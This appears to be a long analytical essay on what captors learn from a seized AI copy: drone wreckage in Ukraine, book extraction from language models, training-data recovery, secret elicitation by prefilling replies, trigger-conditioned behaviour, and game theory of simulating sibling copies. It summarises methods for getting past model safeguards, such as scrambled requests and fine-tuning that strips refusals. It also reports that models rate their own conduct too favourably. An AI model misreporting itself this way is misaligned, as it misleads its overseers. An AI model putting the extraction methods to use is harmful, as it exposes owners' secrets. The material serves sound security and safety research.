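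### Drones recovered in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing a student and two men. In the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported what Ukrainian examiners found in the wreckage of this drone and others like it. The drones had cameras but no antennas, so no operator could have steered them. Each carried a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer from the American chipmaker Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted it, a precaution the EP-3 investigators had recommended for drives 25 years earlier, so the examiners could open the terrain images that kept the drone on course. They also found code showing what kinds of target the developers had trained the drone to recognise, such as propane tanks.

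The terrain images showed the ground along one drone's planned route, so they were of little use after the attack. The list of targets is more valuable because, unlike the MiG-25's airframe, it is evidence of what the developers intended.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. Times reporters photographed the computers of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed their model. But Meduza's summary of the Times article, *NYT* (2026), points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The claims about what the files contained come only from Ukrainian officials.

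Examiners had learned less from the first captures of another Russian drone, the V2U. Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on 9 June 2025. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, the drone had a camera, a laser sensor, a GPS receiver and an Nvidia computer. It also had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which let a Russian operator take control of the drone through Ukraine's mobile network. But Calibre Defence thought it unclear what the developers had trained the drone to attack.

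CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that later examinations found the V2U ran YOLOv5, a publicly available network that finds objects in pictures. Recovered software also suggested that the Russians were working on versions to carry cargo, which nobody could have learned from the existing airframe. Some V2Us have coloured markings on their wings, and CSIS infers that the drones may use these to recognise each other in flight. Anyone with the working network could test this by running it on pictures of drones with and without the markings.

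Hardware recovered without its software reveals much less. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) announced that a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome, contained a Jetson Orin, a computer that Nvidia also sells to students. It said only that this "may indicate" AI. The lack of a suitable computer can be better evidence. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt had advertised AI support for its Orion drone, but CSIS reports that recovered Orions lacked the advanced onboard computing that such software usually needs.

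Owners can also stop a captor from reading the software. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces took apart an American-made Hornet without getting the software that makes it work. The article does not explain why, but the drone needed software to fly, so its makers probably encrypted it or arranged for it to be erased. As a Ukrainian outlet, Euromaidan Press also has reason to play down the loss. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) reports that Ukraine had gone further by putting malware on some drones. The malware made the drones useless to the Russians who captured them and exposed the positions of anyone who tried to fly them.

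A drone's model may soon be out of date. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they can retrain them quickly. The Molniya has also changed. CSIS's report on Russia describes its homing system as following contrast and movement without identifying objects, but the examiners in Zaporizhzhia found one that could recognise propane tanks.

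### The parts of an AI copy

A drone's neural network does little more than label objects in pictures. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text and can answer questions about it. An AI copy doing office or intelligence work also holds documents and passwords. The table divides the contents of such a copy the way the NSA divided the Pueblo's papers.

| Part | What it contains | How a captor gets it | What the owner can do afterwards |
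| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Copies the file | Nothing |
| Memorised text | Passages from the training material | Runs the model and draws them out | Nothing |
| Instructions, memory and working files | Orders, notes and documents for the current job | Reads them, unless they are encrypted | Change any plans they reveal |
| Access credentials | Passwords and digital keys to other systems | Reads them, unless they are encrypted | Cancel them |
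| Dispositions | How the model tends to act in a given situation | Tests it many times | Retrain or replace the model |

A model's weights are the easiest part to copy but the hardest to interpret. Their arrangement reveals the model's size and layout, though a single weight means nothing by itself. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a test of how much inspection alone can reveal. The researchers gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, the roughly 7.1 million weights in the middle layers of a tiny text-predicting network. They asked Claude what kind of text the network was trained on and what evidence in the weights supported its answer. Claude could analyse the weights in any way except by running the network.

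A captor has no reason to accept that restriction. A captor who can run the model can give it any input and get a response, and nearly all successful methods of extracting information from a model depend on this.

### Text memorised in training

A language model repeatedly estimates which token comes next. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Training adjusts the model's weights to improve these estimates, and the weights end up storing some passages from the training text almost word for word.

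Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for 200 books in 14 models whose developers had published the weights. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability p that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct token, given all the text before it. The researchers repeated this calculation every ten characters to the end of the book. They counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, which means one exact copy in a thousand attempts. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the model must give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average. As a check, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published after its training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations,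 no passage reached 10⁻¹³%.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta had used to train it. The share varied widely between books, from about 96% of the first Harry Potter book and 49% of *The Alchemist* to less than 0.4% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. For most of the 200 books tested, it was below 2%. The researchers prompted the model with the opening of the Harry Potter book, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and added only the chapter headings. Using a search method that always picks highly probable text, they got a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

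Commercial models have safeguards of varying strength against this. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models through the ordinary customer interface. They gave a model the opening words of a book, asked for the rest, and kept asking it to continue. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

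| Model | Altered versions of the request tried | Share of the book recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The researchers sent altered requests, with scrambled words, odd capitals or digits in place of letters, until one worked. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. These results came from the best settings found for each model, and most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

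The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 may be low more because its safeguards worked than because it had memorised little. A captor with the weights could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a small set of examples. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models with 81 books. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. The researchers then used only Haruki Murakami's novels to train it to expand plot summaries into full passages. Afterwards it reproduced long stretches of books by other authors, including 69% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

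The average result was much weaker. Across all authors other than Murakami, the fine-tuned models matched about 49% of the words in a book, but three quarters of those words were in runs of only five to nine words. Runs of 50 words or more covered roughly 3% of an average book. Still, the experiment shows that the safeguards had hidden the text without removing it. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while machine-written stories had little effect. The models had probably seen Woolf's novels in their original training, and further training on familiar text seems to bring back other memorised text.

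All these researchers had copies of the books they were trying to extract. Cooper's team supplied the first half of every passage, and Liu's team supplied a plot summary made from the passage it was looking for. A captor looking for an unknown secret report would have neither, and would struggle to recognise the report if it appeared. Cooper and colleagues point out that a passage near their threshold might take a thousand attempts to extract, with nothing to show which of the thousand answers was the real text. A model can also produce genuine text in response to the wrong prompt. After fine-tuning, 23 different prompts from across *Midnight's Children* produced the same passage of the novel.

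Secret documents are also less likely to be memorised than bestsellers. The passages that many different models had memorised were often famous quotations that appear all over the internet. A report that appeared once in the training material would be memorised less than Harry Potter, as *Sandman Slim* was.

The same method would be much better at confirming a suspicion. Suppose a navy captured an enemy's model and feared that the enemy had stolen the navy's submarine manual. It could feed in 50 tokens of the manual at a time and calculate p for the next 50. If p was high for passages that had never been public, the enemy had almost certainly trained the model on the manual. The navy would have learned what its enemy knew about it, as a Soviet reader could have from the intelligence requirements aboard Pueblo. A low p would not rule out the theft, because models don't memorise most of their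 training data.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

A captor may also be able to work out what kind of material the owner used to adapt a model, even without recovering the text. This is easier if the owner started with a public model. According to CSIS, Russia adapts published models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use rather than building large models from scratch. Someone who captured one of these could download the original and compare the two, and any difference would come from what the Russians had added.

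In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning to approximate the training data. Assuming they had none of the real training text, they searched a large collection of public documents for those that would push the original weights in the direction fine-tuning had moved them. They then trained a model on these documents.

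One of their tests used AG News, a standard exercise in sorting news articles by topic. A model trained on randomly chosen documents scored 65%. With the selected documents it scored 80%, against 88% for the expert benchmark, so the method closed about two thirds of the gap. In a second test, on web documents, it closed about three quarters. A captor who used this method would get public texts that have a similar effect to the owner's. These could show that a model had specialised in, say, naval logistics, but they would not include the owner's reports.

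Researchers can also compare the two models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while processing text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* and found that after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, the activations differed in a consistent way even on unrelated text. When they added this difference to the model's activations, the model produced text resembling the fine-tuning material.

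Owners can make these traces much harder to read by mixing other material into the training data. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found this while training models to keep secrets. For their first draft, they trained two of the models only on examples related to the secret, which made one of them unrealistically easy to read from its internals. For the final version, they added ten times as many ordinary conversations. An owner who expected to lose a model could easily do the same.

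### Instructions, working files and credentials

A model's weights normally stay the same while it works, so whatever it needs to know about the current job has to come from text that someone supplies or that the software saves as it runs. An AI copy that sorts intercepted messages, for example, might have instructions listing the units of interest, notes on what analysts already know about them and a folder of recent messages. These would give a captor much of what North Korea got from Pueblo's intelligence requirements and broadcast rolls, in a form that a computer can search.

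A captor who has the files doesn't need to trick the model into revealing them. In one experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to follow an instruction hidden in its prompt and never disclose it. The instruction was in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits that any computer can easily reverse, so a captor with the prompt could decode it directly. To make the exercise worthwhile, the researchers had to use an investigator model too weak to decode Base64.

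Encryption may not protect a copy's files if the copy is running when the captor seizes it, just as it would not have protected an EP-3 laptop with a user logged in.

Credentials work like the keys of a cipher machine. An AI copy that reads email or searches a database needs a password or digital key for each system, and the owner can cancel these within minutes of learning about a loss. Cancelling takes longer if many copies share one credential, as with the GPS key in 2001, and it doesn't protect files that the captor has already downloaded.

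The SIM card in the V2U was a credential of this kind. It gave the drone access to a Ukrainian phone network, and Ukraine's phone companies could presumably look up the captured cards and search for others bought or used in the same way. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem. CSIS attributes the change to jamming, which cannot affect a drone that uses no radio link. The change also left examiners without a SIM card to trace.

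### Questioning a copy

The owner may have trained the model to withhold information, as a navy trains sailors to resist interrogation. Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds of model to test how well this works:

- A word-game model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never used it.
- An instruction model followed the hidden Base64 instruction described above.
- A gender model gave advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, to a man) while denying that it knew the user's gender.

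A second, smaller model then acted as the investigator and tried to guess each secret. In the most effective technique, the researchers began the secret-keeping model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it finish the sentence. In a variation, they had it write the user's half of the conversation, where its training in secrecy applied less strongly. These techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time with the instruction and gender models.

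Almost nothing worked on the word-game model because training had strongly suppressed the secret English word, but results improved when the researchers asked for the word in another language. Reading the secret from the activations of the other two models helped, though less than finishing their sentences did. When a model refuses to answer, it may never use the secret internally, which would leave nothing to find in its activations.

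The success rates somewhat overstate how well a captor would do. The researchers told the investigator what sort of secret to look for. It had only two genders to choose from, so guessing would have been right half the time. For the hidden instruction, it was allowed five guesses. A captor often won't know whether there is a secret. When the researchers applied the same internal methods to the original models, which had no secret, the methods still produced words for the investigator to interpret, but these generally didn't help it and sometimes misled it.

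Compared with the crew of Pueblo, a captured copy has almost no defence against repeated questioning. The captor can save its state, ask a question, restore it and ask again with one word changed. The copy will not remember the earlier attempts, as a sailor asked the same question 5,179 times would, and the captor can run a thousand more attempts at the same time. Liu's team collected 100 answers for every passage, and Ahmed's team was prepared to try 10,000 versions of a request.

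A bigger problem is telling whether the model's answers are true, because language models sometimes produce false statements as fluently as true ones. If two sailors in separate cells drew the same map of a base, their interrogators had some reason to believe it. Agreement between two runs of one model is weaker evidence, since both have the same weights and can repeat the same mistake. The captor needs to check the answers against something outside the model, most obviously the copy's own working files, as the North Koreans could check the crew's answers against Pueblo's manuals.

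Dispositions suit this kind of repeated questioning better than facts do, because the captor wants to know what the model does, and can watch it do it. Someone who wants to know whether a captured drone network would attack an ambulance can run it on a thousand pictures of ambulances. Statistics then give a limit on what the tests could have missed. If a behaviour never appears in n independent tests, its true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n:

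(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without an attack, the captor could conclude that the attack rate is below about one in a thousand, but only for pictures like the ones tested. An owner can train a model to behave differently when it receives a particular signal, as the instruction model did when its prompt contained a line of Base64. A captor who never supplies the signal could run millions of tests without seeing the behaviour.

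Before language models existed, writers worried about the capture of copied human minds. They imagined that a future technology might scan a person's brain and run a copy on a computer. Eckersley and Sandberg (2013), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argued that the danger would depend heavily on computer security, and that such copies could destabilise international politics if computing power proved easy to steal. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of copied minds, in which people would have good reason to fear the theft of a copy.

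An AI copy is a less complete source than a copied person would be. An officer's copied mind would contain his passwords, his orders and his opinion of his commander, and nobody could remove them before it went to sea. The owner of an AI copy can keep secrets out of the training data and supply them only in files that the owner can limit, encrypt or erase. The EP-3 investigators' advice to carry less would therefore work well for an AI copy, if the owner also followed it during training.

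### Protecting the weights

An owner can do nothing about weights once they are stolen, so the only protection is to prevent the theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways an attacker could get them, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. It proposed five levels of security, and the highest should withstand a priority operation by the most capable states.

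In the best-known losses of AI models, someone simply copied a file that the owner had chosen to share. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.

A large model's size offers some protection against theft. Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. If a company limited outgoing data to a megabyte per second, copying the weights would take about 39 hours. At ten kilobytes per second it would take more than five months, and someone would have a good chance of noticing. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, among more than 100 security measures, but its standard at the time did not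 aim to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

Limits on outgoing data cannot protect a model on a drone, ship or laptop when the captor takes the whole computer. The owner then has to rely on encryption and on erasing the key in time, but will at least know that the machine is missing. A thief who copies weights from a data centre leaves the original in place, as Walker did when he photographed key lists, so the owner may go on using the model for years without suspecting that anyone else has it.

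## What one AI copy reveals about the others

When the British took the June 1941 Dolphin keys from a single weather ship, they could read the messages of every German vessel that used the cipher. AI copies can have even more in common, since an owner may run thousands with the same weights, and a captor who takes one has the weights of them all. How much this reveals about another copy depends on what else the two share and how consistently copies with the same weights behave.

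### Captured sensors and shared keys

In the early 2000s, computer scientists worked through a simpler version of this problem for networks of cheap, battery-powered sensors. An army might drop thousands of these sensors from an aircraft, and an enemy could pick some up. Neighbouring sensors need a shared key to encrypt their radio messages, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will land near each other.

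*A Key-Management Scheme for Distributed Sensor Networks* (Eschenauer and Gligor, 2002) rejects the two obvious ways to assign keys to sensors. If every sensor holds the same "mission key", capturing one sensor exposes every link, and the owner cannot cancel that key without cutting off the whole network. If each pair of sensors has its own key, a capture exposes only the captured sensor's links. But in a network of 10,000, each sensor would have to store 9,999 keys, too many for its small memory.

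One compromise is to load each sensor with keys chosen at random from a large pool. If each sensor gets 250 keys from a pool of 100,000, two neighbours have about a 47% chance of sharing one. Those that don't can agree on a key through other sensors. An enemy who captures one sensor gets 0.25% of the pool.

Chan, Perrig and Song (2003), in *Random Key Predistribution Schemes for Sensor Networks*, worked out the effect of several captures. The chance that one captured sensor lacks a given key is 1 − k/P, so the chance that x of them all lack it is (1 − k/P)ˣ. The enemy can therefore read this share of the links between the remaining sensors:

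share exposed = 1 − (1 − k/P)ˣ

With 250 keys from a pool of 100,000, 50 captures expose about 12% of the other links, and 277 captures expose half. These shares don't depend on the size of the network.

Chan and colleagues suggested that capturing a sensor in such a network should not expose more links elsewhere than the sensor had itself. Otherwise an enemy would capture sensors mainly for what they reveal about the others. They estimated that a network that gives each sensor 200 random keys meets this standard only if it has no more than 1,159 sensors, assuming the owner can tolerate losing a tenth of all links.

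Identical weights resemble the mission key. If every copy holds the entire pool, k equals P, so the formula gives 100% after one capture, and a second captured copy adds no new weights. But the owner can give each copy its own credentials, like the separate keys for each pair of sensors. Instructions usually fall in between, because many copies may share standing orders while each has its own job details.

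The weights help a captor work out how a sibling would probably respond to a given input, but the captor has to know or guess that input. They don't let the captor read the sibling's files or conversations. In this respect, the captor gains less than an enemy with the mission key, who can read the other sensors' messages.

### Predicting a sibling's price

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied games in which one player can give up some of their payoff to run the other's program in advance, learn what it will do and choose the best reply. They proved that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the simulated player never benefits. Someone who captures a copy of an AI can also profit when both sides want a deal, as in a sale.

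Suppose an AI copy is buying something, and the most it will pay is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. The seller has no costs and names one price, which the copy accepts if it is within the limit. At a price of p, the chance of a sale is 1 − p/100, so the seller's expected income is:

p × (1 − p/100)

This is highest at a price of 50. If the seller has captured another copy of the buyer with the same limit, the seller can offer that copy one price after another, find the highest price it accepts, and ask the real buyer for exactly that.

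| | Seller does not know the limit | Seller knows the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price asked | 50 | The buyer's limit |
| Sales that fail | Half | None |
| Seller's expected gain | 25 | 50 |
| Buyer's expected gain | 12.5 | 0 |

Half of the seller's extra 25 comes out of the buyer's gain, and the other half comes from sales that would have failed at a price of 50.

A rough prediction is enough. If the captured sibling shows only that the limit is somewhere between 50 and 70, the seller's best price is 50, because asking 60 would lose half the sales. At 50 the sale always goes through, and the buyer pays an average of 10 less than its limit.

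A copy captured on another job can reveal the buyer's price limit if the copies estimate what something is worth from public information. The seller can give the captured copy the same information and see what it would pay. The captured copy would not reveal a limit that the owner wrote into the buyer's instructions for this purchase.

An owner who knows about the capture can benefit from the seller's knowledge. Suppose the owner changes the copies to refuse any price above 1, and the seller learns this by running an up-to-date copy. The seller has no costs, so selling for 1 is better than not selling. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game with the same logic, in which the simulator's payoff falls from 2 to 1 because the other player expects the simulation and commits to a different move. This works only if the owner knows or suspects that someone is running a copy, so a captor has the same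 reason for secrecy that the British had with U-110. The owner also loses any purchase from a seller who has no copy and asks more than 1.

Sometimes an owner benefits when others can run a copy. In another of their examples, a customer is deciding whether to trust a company's AI with $100,000. If the customer can't test the AI, they refuse, because the company could have told it to steal the money. If a test costs $7,000, the game has a stable outcome in which the customer tests the AI five times in six and the company cheats 7% of the time. The customer then expects to gain $16,250 and the company $25,000. So an owner whose copies are trustworthy may lose little, or even gain, when a potential partner examines one. The owner is in danger when a rival examines a copy, or when a copy helps others predict something the owner needs to keep unpredictable.

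### When the random draw happens elsewhere

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Suppose a captor needs to match a sibling's coin. The captor runs the captured copy 1,000 times and finds that it shows heads half the time. The captor now knows the sibling's policy but still wins only half the games. If the copy had shown heads 60% of the time, the captor could win 60% of the games by always showing heads.

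*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors. Learning that a robot plays each move a third of the time is "entirely unhelpful", but someone who can predict its random draw wins every game. The paper also considers an owner who picks at random from three robots, each of which always plays the same move. Anyone who inspects the chosen robot learns its move. However, a captor usually holds a different robot from the one it will face, though both have the same owner. If the owner picks each robot's move separately at random, a captured robot that always plays rock reveals nothing about the next one.

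A language model's weights give only the probability of each possible next token. The software running the model then picks one at random, so a captor who has the weights normally can't predict which. But if the owner starts the random number generator from the same value on every copy, the captor could reproduce each pick.

A test is also less useful for building trust when it reveals only the odds of cooperation. In the 2024 paper's version of the trust game, a successful deal earns each side 20 and a theft costs the customer 100. The robot's owner can set it to cooperate five times in six, which leaves the customer barely willing to trust it and with no expected profit to cover the cost of a test. The customer then has no reason to test, and without a test the only stable outcome is that the customer refuses the deal.

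### How alike copies behave

A prediction about another copy can also fail because that copy differs from the captured one. Its owner may have given it different instructions or trained it further, and it will have built up its own memory. Even copies with identical weights and instructions can give different answers, because a language model often writes out a line of reasoning before it responds, and random word choices early in the text affect everything after them.

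Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied repeated probability estimates from two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. The cases included patients who might have kidney disease and players who might be the hidden villain in the party game Werewolf. For each case, they had a model reason five times, then took five probability estimates from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning.

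They then used a model's answers after one line of reasoning to predict its answers after another. This usually worked better than chance, so a captured copy reveals something about its siblings' opinions. But answers from the same line of reasoning were generally a better guide, sometimes much better. To predict a particular sibling well, a captor would need that sibling's working notes as well as its weights.

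Differences between copies can build up over a long task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five AI agents five times each on 50 professional tasks, in the same configuration every time, and sorted the scores into pass, partial and fail. The share of tasks whose result changed from run to run ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, 27% to 42% of tasks switched between pass and fail for models that included Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

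These runs shared both weights and instructions, so they were about as alike as copies can be. Even so, a captor who watched a single run would often be wrong about the next. Repeating the runs helps because the variation is concentrated in certain tasks. In five runs of a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. A captor with this record would know which 12 tasks another copy could almost certainly do, and which other 12 it might or might not do.

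Pass and fail scores probably exaggerate how differently copies behave, since one small mistake can ruin a long task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared the steps as well as the results. They ran 15 models five times on each task and, where possible, turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words. The results were still only modestly consistent, because tiny rounding differences and the load on the servers can change an answer. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. So a captor could learn which actions other copies typically take more easily than the order in which they will take them.

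Rabanser and colleagues also found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning altered the results of many models. This matters to a captor who has the weights but has to guess another copy's instructions. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists ambiguous instructions, randomness and changes of plan as possible causes of differences between runs. A captor who has the instructions can at least see where they are ambiguous and test each reading.

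Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The small networks on drones should be even more predictable, since they normally use no random sampling. Two copies of the same network should give the same picture almost exactly the same label.

Later training can make a captured copy a poor guide to its successors. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 19 of the 66 tasks and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 37. Anyone who judged the new model by the old one would have been wrong about at least 18 tasks. Some of the difference may come from the software around the models, which Sediqin and colleagues did not control in this test.

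### Asking the copy or running it

Asking a captured copy how its siblings behave hardly works, though it would be the easiest way to use one. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave 12 model versions nine sets of tests, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They compared several ways of predicting in which situations a model would behave badly. The table gives each method's average correlation with the model's actual behaviour, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is useless.

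| Method of prediction | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Describe the situation and ask the model what it would do | 0.04 |
| Show the model the exact test questions and ask | 0.24 |
| Run the model on invented situations of the same kind | 0.14 |
| Average the measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models also described themselves too favourably. They admitted to less harmful behaviour than they predicted for "capable AI agents in general".

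The low figure for invented situations suggests that captors could be misled by tests they make up. A navy that wanted to know how an enemy's copies would respond to a blockade might invent a dozen blockades and run the captured copy on them, but these could differ from the real one in ways that change the response. Rerunning a model on the real tests predicted its behaviour much better than invented situations did.

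The figure of 0.53 shows how much an adversary could learn by testing other companies' models, without capturing anything. How much a captured copy adds depends on the question. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each test was specific to one model. The share was only about 4% for which academic subjects are hard for a model, so almost any model would do as a substitute. It was as much as 97% for whether agents obey a set policy, so a captor would need the copy itself.

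A captor can learn more about how other copies would act by asking the captured one about a particular case than by asking about its character. For the most capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested, one probability estimate from the model predicted its decisions over 90% as well as all its other answers combined. A captor who wants to know whether another copy would order a medical test should show the captured one the patient's details and ask how likely the disease is.

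### What the owner can replace

Credentials are the quickest thing to replace after a capture, and most of the EP-3's keys were replaced quickly. Eschenauer and Gligor designed a way to cancel a captured sensor's keys. A controller broadcasts a signed list of the keys, and every other sensor deletes any it holds. If each sensor holds 250 keys drawn from a pool of 100,000, the others lose less than one key each on average. If each AI copy has its own credentials, the other copies lose none when a captured copy's credentials are cancelled.

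Instructions are also quick to replace. The owner can rewrite them and send them to every connected copy at once, though a copy aboard a submerged submarine would keep its old instructions until it next made contact. Because models are sensitive to wording, new instructions should make the other copies somewhat harder to predict. The captor can still run the captured copy with a guess at the new instructions.

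Replacing the weights means training a model again, which can take months if a large one is trained from scratch. In the meantime, the owner has to keep using the exposed model or do without it. Fine-tuning the existing model is faster and changes its behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar found when they trained four models on records of the models' own conduct. But it leaves much of the old model in place. In the experiments on extracting books, for example, models still contained text that developers had trained them not to reveal.

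A captured model might still be useful after its owner replaces it with a completely new one. If the average behaviour of models from several companies predicts another model's behaviour fairly well, the owner's old model will probably predict the new one's at least partly, especially if the owner trained both on similar data.

An owner can limit the damage from a loss by training a spare model in advance and keeping it off every exposed machine, as a navy might keep its reserve keys ashore. Replacing the weights would then take only as long as sending out a large file. The owner can also divide the work among several models. With ten models in equal use, one captured copy would expose a tenth of the fleet's weights, and ten copies taken at random would expose about 65%, by the same formula as for the sensors. But the owner would have to train ten models, and if they were too alike, a captor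 could still use one to help predict the others.

### A loss that leaves nothing missing

An owner won't replace a stolen secret until it knows of the theft. Eschenauer and Gligor wanted sensors to erase their keys if anyone opened the case, and compared the sensors' problem to that of British agents in occupied Europe, who carried keys printed on silk so that they could cut them up and burn them. The same precaution could protect an AI copy on a drone or laptop, but it wouldn't stop a thief who, like Walker, copies the secret and leaves the original in place.

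A single captured sensor is also easy to overlook, since the owner may blame radio interference for its silence. Chan and colleagues therefore proposed a variant in which two sensors need at least two keys in common to form a link. In their example, an enemy who captured 50 sensors could read 4.7% of the other links instead of 9.5%, but one who captured a large number could read more than before. They accepted this because it pushed attackers towards large operations, which are harder to hide. When AI copies have identical weights, an attacker never needs a large operation, because capturing one copy is enough.

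The captor's use of the copy may give the owner the best chance of noticing the capture. In the example of the sale, a seller who asks 50 loses half the sales, so would complete ten in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. A seller who always asked for exactly the buyer's limit would complete all ten and soon look suspicious. A careful captor would ask 50 most of the time and save the copy for the largest purchases, giving up much of the profit. The Allies made a similar sacrifice when they tried to have an aircraft sight each U-boat before attacking it.
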